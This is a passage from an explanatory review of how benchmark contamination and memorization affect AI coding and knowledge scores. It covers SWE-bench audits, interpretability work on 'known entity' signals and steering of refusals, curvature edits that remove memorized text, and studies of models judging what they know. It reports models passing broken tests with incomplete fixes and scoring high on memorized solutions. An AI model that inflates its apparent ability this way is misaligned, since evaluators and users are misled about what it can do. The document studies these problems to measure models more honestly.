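| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every cut-off, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

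### What a stable lead leaves open

The result shows that the lead did not depend mainly on problems where the auditor saw signs of copying, and that Anthropic had not picked a convenient cut-off. This is useful evidence because a lead that came entirely from copied patches would have disappeared when the filter removed them.

However, changing the cut-off doesn't help with memories the auditor can't detect. A model might remember which file contained the bug, or what the hidden tests required, and write the code in its own way. Its patch would look original and stay in the comparison at almost every cut-off. The auditor is best at detecting verbatim recollection, but remembering the idea behind a problem's solution might raise the score just as much.

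A stable lead is also weak evidence that the scores themselves are accurate. If memory had raised both models' scores by ten points, the lead would be the same as if it had raised neither. Comparisons between Claude models could easily miss such a shared increase, because the models may have trained on much of the same public code. Anthropic's claim is about the improvement from one model to the next and does not establish that Mythos Preview could fix 93.9% of comparable new bugs.

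The small change in the lead can also hide a large difference on the flagged problems. If a filter removes a share f of the problems, then:

Change in lead = f × (lead on removed problems − lead on remaining problems)

If Mythos Preview's lead shrinks by 3.5 points when the filter removes 15% of the problems, its lead was about 23 points larger on the removed problems than on the rest (3.5/0.15). If the filter removes only 8%, the difference is about 44 points. Mythos Preview was therefore much further ahead on problems that looked memorized on the benchmark where its lead shrank most.

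As Anthropic put flagged problems back, Mythos Preview's score stayed about the same while the older models' scores fell. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve.

The filter itself could cause part of the pattern. A patch that works is more likely to resemble the gold patch than one that fails, so the auditor will tend to flag problems that at least one model solved. Because Mythos Preview solved the most, removing flagged problems takes away more of its successes. Anthropic calls the procedure conservative because it also removes problems that only the older models may have memorized.

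Other tests provide some independent evidence. Anthropic reports similar gains on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with the trend in AI progress and puts it a month or two ahead on many high-quality benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The larger lead could come from memorization, as the analysis warns, or from a particular strength in coding.

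### Remade charts and an omitted benchmark

Anthropic used altered problems for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, because it had found most of the questions and answers in its training data. People changed 100 items so that the correct answer was different, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest.

Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Models that relied heavily on stored answers should have scored lower, so this is good evidence against heavy reliance. But the new versions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from memory. With 100 items, a score of about 86% also has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Counting how often each model gave the old answer to a new version would have made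 the test more sensitive.

Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images, because many of the images were in its training data. Only a few questions were easy to alter without changing their difficulty, and most of those were about charts and figures, so a score on them would not have represented the rest.

### Later system cards

In June 2026, Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. For memorization, it referred readers to its earlier check of Mythos Preview. That check may be informative about the benchmark, but it can't show which solutions a newer model has memorized.

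The SWE-bench section of the Opus 5 card, in July, gives no memorization check. Anthropic did add DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. The card also includes FrontierCode, which uses real pull requests but has stricter grading. The three benchmarks rank the models differently:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
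| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2% | 80% | 64.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.8% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | 53.4% | 53.5% | 47.5% |

OpenAI's model was about 15 points behind the Claude models on SWE-bench Pro but slightly ahead on DeepSWE. This pattern would be expected if the Claude models had memorized more of SWE-bench Pro, but it is weak evidence because the tasks differ in many other ways and the Claude models also lead on FrontierCode.

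DeepSWE's tests also have a familiar flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, notes that DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit only one reference solution and reject equally good alternatives. Writing new tasks ensures that models haven't seen the solutions, but the grading can still be unfair. By September, Anthropic had stopped listing SWE-bench Verified but still reported SWE-bench Pro, on which Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%.

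### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes a second audit. By then, the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score matches the one Anthropic published for Mythos 5 on June 9, which suggests the audit appeared after that date.

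An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents, which could run the tests and inspect the code, then examined these tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

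In SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict or checked for things the description had left out, and some descriptions pointed models toward the wrong behaviour. These flaws mostly lower scores. Other tests checked too little, which raises scores because an incomplete fix could pass.

The score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks passed, is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so by their count the model passed at least 105 broken ones. They considered weak tests the main problem in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws. It could have inferred what the tests required or remembered the original fix. The second audit assessed task quality and did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

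OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, but it did not name a replacement. AI developers now report results on several newer tests side by side. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading. On this version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

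Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test based on private code licensed from companies, so the solutions are not on the public internet. Fable 5.1 had the best result, solving 38.8% of the tasks. It scored 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, but the gap does not measure contamination, because nobody has matched the two tests for difficulty. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, each worth ten percentage points.

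Public code can still be useful for testing models if the task makes the code hard to recall. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* argues that a model may be unable to recall the original code from the program's behaviour, even if it trained on that code. This is plausible, but a model might recognise a well-known program from its name or documentation.

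In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every coding leaderboard publish a record of its audits. The record would include checks for leaked solutions, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset available. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview came close to this for one model, but readers would also need the list of removed problems to check the result or repeat it with a newer model.

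## Signals inside a model that mark a name or a problem as known

The tests described so far use what a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to text. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while reading a question. Some of these numbers differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, and changing them can make a model decline a question it could answer, or answer one it should decline. Other researchers have looked directly for memory and reasoning in a model's activity or weights.

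### Finding a "known" signal

A language model processes text in layers and represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Each number is usually hard to interpret because it contributes to many unrelated things. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that convert the list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. The autoencoder then approximately rebuilds the original list from the few non-zero entries. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the number of non-zero entries. The entries, called latents, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a sentiment. Each latent has a direction, which is the fixed pattern of numbers it adds to the internal state when active.

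The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and prompted Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is imperfect, because a model can correctly guess a fact about an unfamiliar entity or get the requested facts wrong about a familiar one.

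For each latent, they then measured how often it was active on the last token of a name:

Known score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A latent's known score is the fraction of known entities it is active for minus the fraction of unknown ones, so a latent active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The unknown score reverses the subtraction. To find latents that work for every type of entity, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types. A latent that scored 0.85 for films, cities and songs but 0.30 for players would rank below one that scored 0.60 for all four.

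The best latents were in the middle layers. The top "known" latent responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and the top "unknown" latent responded to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

The "known" latent was active even when the text contained no question, as in "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men". Gemma also processes text from left to right, so the signal at a name must concern the name itself and cannot depend on whether the model has found the answer to a later question. But the signal may reflect how many facts the model can recall about the name as well as how often the name appeared in training. Famous names rank high on both, and the researchers sorted entities by the facts the model could recall. Reder and Ritter had the same difficulty separating knowledge from exposure with arithmetic problems until they varied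 the two independently.

### Strengthening and blocking the signal

To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction to the model's internal state, a technique known as steering:

New state = old state + α × direction

Without modification, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" latent made it decline nearly all questions about every type of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

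Strengthening the "known" latent had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. In one atypical case, the model with the strengthened latent invented an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whereas the unmodified model declined to answer.

The researchers steered the model with a signal about twice the typical size of its internal state, which may create conditions that never arise in ordinary use. Blocking a signal avoids this problem. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply, so the model apparently uses this direction when it ordinarily declines. They had found the latents in the base model, which suggests that chat training connected an existing signal to refusal.

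The "unknown" signal also seems to interfere with retrieval. In Gemma, attention heads move facts about a name to the position where the model produces its answer, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" latent reduced their attention even to known names. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, steering changed the answer only slightly, and the model leaned toward "yes" even for entities it did not know.

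Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects on refusals. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later used the latents in a method for making models forget information, but it did not independently check the finding. A study of a larger commercial model came closer to an independent check.

### Claude declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, which are similar to latents. They traced which features strengthened or weakened one another, then changed groups of features in the original model to see whether its responses changed as predicted.

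The researchers tested Claude on Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. When they had it continue a sentence about the sport he plays, it wrote "Pickleball", which is a reasonable continuation because a sport normally comes next in such a sentence. When they asked it the question as a chat assistant, it responded with an apology that it could find no definite record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a person and the assistant activate this group, so Claude declines by default. Another group, of "unknown name" features, adds to the effect. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress both groups, and Claude gives the answer.

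The researchers tested this explanation by changing the "known" features for four questions:

| Question | Usual response | Change to "known" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | An invented answer |
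| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Weakened substantially | Declines |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Batson is one of the study's authors. Claude wrongly credited Karpathy with a famous paper on recognising images with deep neural networks. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They were apparently still strong enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. Once Claude had begun to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess.

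One wrong answer does not show that Claude lacked the fact. Claude might have stored the title of a real paper by Karpathy and failed to retrieve it. Either way, the explanation for why it did not decline would be much the same, because the features responded to Karpathy's name and not to the fact requested.

Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to change features far beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects, so they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successful ones.

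The "can't answer" side of the mechanism can also respond to things other than whether the model knows the answer. A 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a prompt that led Claude to play a preschool child, which strengthened an "I don't know" feature even though Claude normally knew the answer to the question.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied errors like the Karpathy answer using 12,293 factual prompts. A model might complete a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Chicago", a city that often appears alongside his name, instead of Honolulu. It might also wrongly name Portland as the birthplace of someone it has no stored information about. Only the error about Obama draws on what the model has stored about the person.

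To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to distinguish correct answers from errors based on the model's internal state. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for unassociated errors, but between 0.58 and 0.69 for associated errors, not far above guessing. Using the probability of the answer instead gave an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated errors, which is no better than guessing.

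Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it depended strongly on the name, as correct answers do, so the two were bound to look alike in that respect. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in ways the sorting did not guarantee, such as how much the prediction depended on the model's representation of the name. The classifiers for unassociated errors may therefore have detected whether the model was drawing on stored knowledge rather than whether the answer was true.

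Associated errors were much more common for well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided subjects into three groups by the number of people who viewed their Wikipedia pages:

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up 1 of 95 errors (about 1%) on the least popular subjects and 14 of 48 (29%) on the most popular. A model is more often right about famous subjects, but its errors about them are less likely to be detectable from its internal state.

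Models are also harder to train to decline questions that lead to associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised refusals of similar questions to only 33%.

### How far this resembles cue familiarity in people

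The familiar name Karpathy encouraged Claude to try to answer, much as familiar numbers encouraged Reder's participants to choose "retrieve" for switched arithmetic problems whose answers they had never learned. In both cases, familiarity did not guarantee that the answer was available.

The evidence that familiarity alone drives the decision is weaker for models than for people. Schunn and colleagues used blank trials to separate familiarity from knowledge of the answer, whereas Ferrando and colleagues labelled a name as known if the model could recall facts about it. Koriat's accessibility account would fit the Karpathy case about as well as cue familiarity does, because the name evidently led the model to recall deep learning and a famous paper on it. An experiment closer to the human one would train a model on invented names, repeating some of them many times without any facts, and then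 check whether the "known" latents activate for the repeated names.

Claude and Reder's participants also had different defaults. Claude tends to decline because it was trained as an assistant, and familiarity removes that tendency. When Claude was just continuing text, it readily guessed Batkin's sport. Reder's participants had no default of declining, and a large reward for correct retrieval encouraged them to risk relying on memory. Pretending to be a small child strengthened Claude's "I don't know" feature, whereas a person who did the same would presumably still find a question familiar.

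A signal about the question therefore plays a similar role in people and models, helping determine whether they attempt an answer. These studies give no evidence that models feel familiarity as people do, or that the signal arises in the same way in both.

### A direction between memory and reasoning

A "known" signal concerns names. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal that would separate recalling an answer from working one out. They gave models questions that seemed to need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that seemed to need memory, such as the capital of the United States. They recorded the internal state at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

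Direction = average state on reasoning questions − average state on memory questions

A question's position along this direction is a single score, which is higher for questions that resemble the reasoning group. The researchers put school mathematics problems from GSM8K and its multilingual version in the reasoning group, and Chinese humanities exam questions and factual questions from PopQA in the memory group. GPT-4o sorted the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by rating how much reasoning each one needed, from 0 to 1.

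The direction separated the two groups in all four model families tested. Scores along it also rose with GPT-4o's ratings, with correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which probably need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups.

Hong and colleagues then steered the models toward the reasoning side for reasoning questions and toward the memory side for memory questions, choosing the strength on separate questions. This table shows accuracy before and after steering:

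| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

The direction clearly has some effect on answers, but most of the gains outside MMLU-Pro are small. Another test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Moving the internal state to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Because all the original answers were wrong, changing an answer could only help. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so replacing a wrong answer at random would succeed about 11% of the time. The steering did better than that, but comparing its result with 0%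 overstates its effect.

Hong and colleagues also looked for contamination. They found that steering models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the altered problems of GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and that steering them slightly toward memory improved GSM8K scores a little. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and were partly answering from memory. This is possible, but any disturbance to a model may lower accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic because its numbers are larger. Ruling that out would require a reference set.

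### What the direction may be detecting

The two groups of questions differ in subject and wording as well as in the kind of thinking they seem to need. Hong and colleagues argue that such surface differences don't explain the separation, because the same direction separated questions across subjects, formats and languages. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the idea on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length.

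A single direction inside the model separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But a classifier that used only the words in each question reached 0.991. Question length had been almost as informative in Nabi's first attempt, before he matched the groups for length. The result replicates the separation but doesn't show whether the direction reflects reasoning or just how a mathematics problem looks.

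Nabi then repeated the analysis on a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A new direction again separated the groups perfectly, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Someone else had trained the second version, so other differences in training may have contributed to the change. Even so, a direction found in one version of a model may not work in the next.

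Neither study checked the labels question by question. A model can recall the answer to a well-known mathematics problem or work out a fact it has never read. Nabi therefore uses the term "factual recall" questions and avoids the word "memorization". If a model has memorized a GSM8K answer, a direction that detects mathematics would still place the question on the reasoning side.

### Removing memorized text from the weights

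Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined the weights of OLMo 2 7B without sorting questions in advance. Curvature measures how sharply a trained model's loss on a text rises when its weights move in a direction that matters for that text. For a single memorized text, the loss rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights is enough to stop the model from reproducing the exact wording.

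The pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction supports a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for each of 100 texts, while another supports a single memorized text and has a curvature of 20 for that text and 0 for the rest. The average is 1 for the general direction and only 20/100 = 0.2 for the other. Each memorized text depends on different directions, so these directions have low average curvature, while directions that support shared skills have higher average curvature.

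The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components from some of the weights in three of the model's 32 layers. Given the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized, the model reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly 99.9% of the time before the edit and 3.4% of the time afterwards. For famous historical quotations, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method that learns from examples of memorized text left 60% of the quotations intact because it had not trained on them. The curvature method did not need such examples to calculate the edit, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to change.

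The edit affected other abilities unequally:

| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 20, 80 and 160, and gave the correct total of 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the total as 220, because it could still plan the solution but could no longer do the last addition.

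This could mean that the model had memorized sums. Arithmetic could also depend on precise calculating machinery that few other tasks use, which would look flat on average for the same reason as memorized text. Merullo and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish the two explanations, since their edit removes anything narrowly used, not only memorized text. On factual questions, the model similarly kept most of its accuracy for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78% of it for the names of company chief executives.

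The figures for logic can overstate how well an edited model reasons. Some of the logic questions have only two possible answers, so a model that scored 60% before an edit and guessed afterwards would still keep 83% of its score. In one published example of improved logic, the edited model also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The expression "False or not (True) and False" is False, but the original model answered True. The edited model answered False, but it made the same mistake as the original, evaluating "False or not (True)" as True, and then combined the parts in the wrong order.

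MMLU-Pro provides a fairer comparison because its subjects share a format. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science stayed at about 26%. A general decline therefore cannot fully explain the drop in mathematics, although the model did become somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Using internal signals to test for contamination

All of these methods require access to a model's weights or internal activity. Developers could use them on their own models, but outside evaluators could use them only on models with public weights, which excludes Claude and GPT.

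A signal that marks names as known would be of little use for most benchmarks, because a model can recognize "Seattle" without having seen a particular problem that mentions it. Evaluators would need a signal that marks the whole question as known, and even that would not show whether the model had stored the answer.

A direction like Hong and colleagues' would need different labels. Developers could create them by training a copy of a model on a random half of a benchmark, then look for a direction that separates those questions from the rest. The two halves would have the same subject and style, so differences in wording could not explain the separation. Developers would then have to show that the direction also identifies contaminated questions in a model whose training they did not control, which Nabi's results make doubtful. Latents raise a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic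 Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that passing the same text through another model is not evidence that latents keep their meaning in that model.

The curvature edit could be combined with a reference set. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and 70% on the reference set, and the edit lowers both scores to 50%. Damage to arithmetic should affect both sets about equally, so losing the 10-point advantage would suggest that the advantage came from memory. Keeping the advantage would not rule out contamination. OLMo kept 74% to 86% of its accuracy on factual questions after the edit, so links between questions and answers can evidently survive when verbatim recitation does not.

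Curvature also seems better suited to measuring memorization across a model than to judging single questions. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators, using a curvature that measures how the loss responds to changes in the image rather than in the weights. This curvature could show when in training a model had begun to memorize, but its value at an individual image did not reflect how many copies of that image were in the training data.

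## Asking models whether they know the answer

Anyone can ask a model whether it knows an answer, even without access to its weights. Developers use the model's reply to decide when a system should answer, search for information or pass the question to a stronger model. The reply is useful only if it changes when the model's knowledge changes.

### A score for the feeling of knowing

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, borrow the psychologists' term for a model's judgment that it can answer a question, without implying that the model feels anything. They ask the model whether it can answer correctly, then compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no":

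J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, J is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A score above 0.5 counts as a yes.

An illusion is a yes for a question the model gets wrong, and an omission is a no for a question it gets right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Asked whether it knows the answer, it outputs yes for 45 of those 60 and for 10 of the other 40. Its omission rate is 15/60 = 25%, and its illusion rate is 10/40 = 25%. Fu and colleagues also report an AUROC for how well J separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

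### New facts, worse self-judgment

Fu and colleagues trained seven models on answers to general knowledge questions from a set called TriviaQA, then tested them on other questions from the same set:

| Model | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
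| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but six became worse at judging whether they knew the answer. Qwen2.5-3B gained 12 percentage points in accuracy while its AUROC fell by 0.22, almost to the level of guessing. Most of the other drops were small, and the two smallest models were already poor at judging what they knew. In a separate run with the Qwen models, the 3B model again showed a large drop, and the 7B model's AUROC fell more than it had in the first run, from 0.735 to 0.592.

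Training made Qwen2.5-3B more underconfident. It output "no" for 86% of the questions it answered correctly, up from 68% before training. Qwen2.5-32B became more overconfident, and output "yes" for 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%.

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, going through them five times, and kept 1,000 others for testing:

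| | Accuracy, training questions | AUROC, training questions | Accuracy, held-out questions | AUROC, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 0.702 | 67.2% | 0.688 |
| After training | 87.4% | 0.458 | 54.6% | 0.519 |

This time, training lowered accuracy on the held-out questions by nearly 13 points, so it damaged the model's existing knowledge as well as adding to it. The model also began answering yes to almost every question. The exact size of the drop in AUROC is uncertain, because three further runs with slightly different settings averaged 0.627 on the held-out questions, though all three were below the original 0.688.

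Measuring confidence by the probability of the model's answer had the same problem. The AUROC of this measure fell from 0.730 to 0.541 on held-out questions.

### Updating the judgment along with the knowledge

Fu and colleagues propose a remedy in three stages. They first have the model answer each training question 32 times in its own words. If it says Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, they change only the name to Jane Austen and train the model on the name alone. This should disturb the rest of its behaviour less than training on ready-made answers. They save copies of the model during training.

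In the second stage, they check which questions each saved copy can answer, then train a separate set of weight changes to predict this. The correct prediction for a question may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the model cannot succeed by memorizing one label per question.

The third stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes brief reasoning, says yes or no, and then either answers or explains why it can't. If the question is one the model should be able to answer, a yes followed by a correct answer earns 2 points and any no loses a point. If the model can't answer it, a well-explained no earns only half a point, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

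Results on the held-out questions:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After corrected answers | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After judgment training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The first stage preserved accuracy but made self-judgment worse, so protecting the model's knowledge is not enough to protect its self-judgment. Most of the recovery came from training the judgment directly. After all three stages, the model still answered yes for 43% of the questions it got wrong. A different method of training the judgment reached an AUROC of 0.810 on a model that had learned no new facts, so the remedy restores good self-judgment after an update but does not improve on what was possible without one.

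The judgment also has to be retrained as the model is updated. When Fu and colleagues trained it once and then taught the model two more batches of facts, illusions rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. When they retrained the judgment after each batch, illusions ended at 19.5%.

### Confidence without a correct answer

Koriat's accessibility account holds that people feel they know an answer when a lot comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen2.5-7B model whose judgment they had trained. On 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when the model gave the same wrong answer more than 80% of the time. The overall correlation was modest (0.24).

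They also put short pieces of text in front of 1,460 questions, leaving out any that contained the right answer:

| Added text | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Related but incorrect sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic made the model more confident and slightly less accurate, while unrelated words made it much less confident without reducing its accuracy. Koriat found a similar pattern with wrong letters in people. The result does not rule out cue familiarity, because related text could also make the question seem more familiar. Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on the model before training it, so the training may have created this sensitivity.

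### What this implies for a contaminated model

Training a model on test questions and their answers is one way to contaminate it. Fu and colleagues trained a model this way, although they were not studying contamination. The model then answered yes almost every time it was asked whether it knew the answer, and it was right on 87.4% of the questions it had trained on and 54.6% of the others. An evaluator who used only the familiar questions would find the model's confidence mostly justified, even though that confidence would be badly misplaced on new questions of the same kind.

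Ordinary contamination may have a weaker effect. A benchmark question usually makes up a tiny part of the training data, whereas this model was trained on 5,000 questions five times with no other data in between. Training on short answers may also have changed how the model responds to any yes-or-no question.

A model may have memorized an answer even if it outputs "no" when asked whether it knows it. Qwen2.5-3B output "no" for most of the questions it could answer, so a low feeling-of-knowing score would be poor evidence that a model had not seen a test.

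### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two different measures of a model's confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it states 70% confidence. Confidence discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same six right:

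| | Confidence when right (6 questions) | Confidence when wrong (4 questions) | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 95.4% | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because it states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence doesn't show which six answers are right. Model B is far too confident, but anyone who notices the pattern can accept the answers at 99% and reject those at 90%. Adjusting the numbers would fix Model B's calibration but could not make Model A's confidence informative.

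Discrimination is also difficult to measure. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy is sensitive to response bias, such as a general tendency to report high confidence. The AUROC avoids this problem but still depends on how well people do the task itself, according to *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*

Suppose a person does a task with two possible answers, and their confidence makes full use of the evidence behind each answer. Under the standard model of such tasks, their AUROC will be about 0.66 if they are right 69% of the time and about 0.80 if they are right 84% of the time. Better evidence makes right answers more common and easier to tell from wrong ones, so AUROC rises when the task gets easier, even if the person's self-knowledge has not improved.

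Meta-d′ corrects for this. Psychologists first measure d′, the strength of the evidence behind the person's answers on the task. They then calculate meta-d′, the d′ that would have produced the person's confidence ratings if those ratings had used all the evidence. The ratio meta-d′/d′ shows how much of the evidence reached the confidence judgment. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* explains that a ratio of 1 is ideal and a lower ratio means some evidence was lost. In the example, the ratio would be 1 at both levels of accuracy. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 would have a ratio of 0.5.

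### Training models to know what they know

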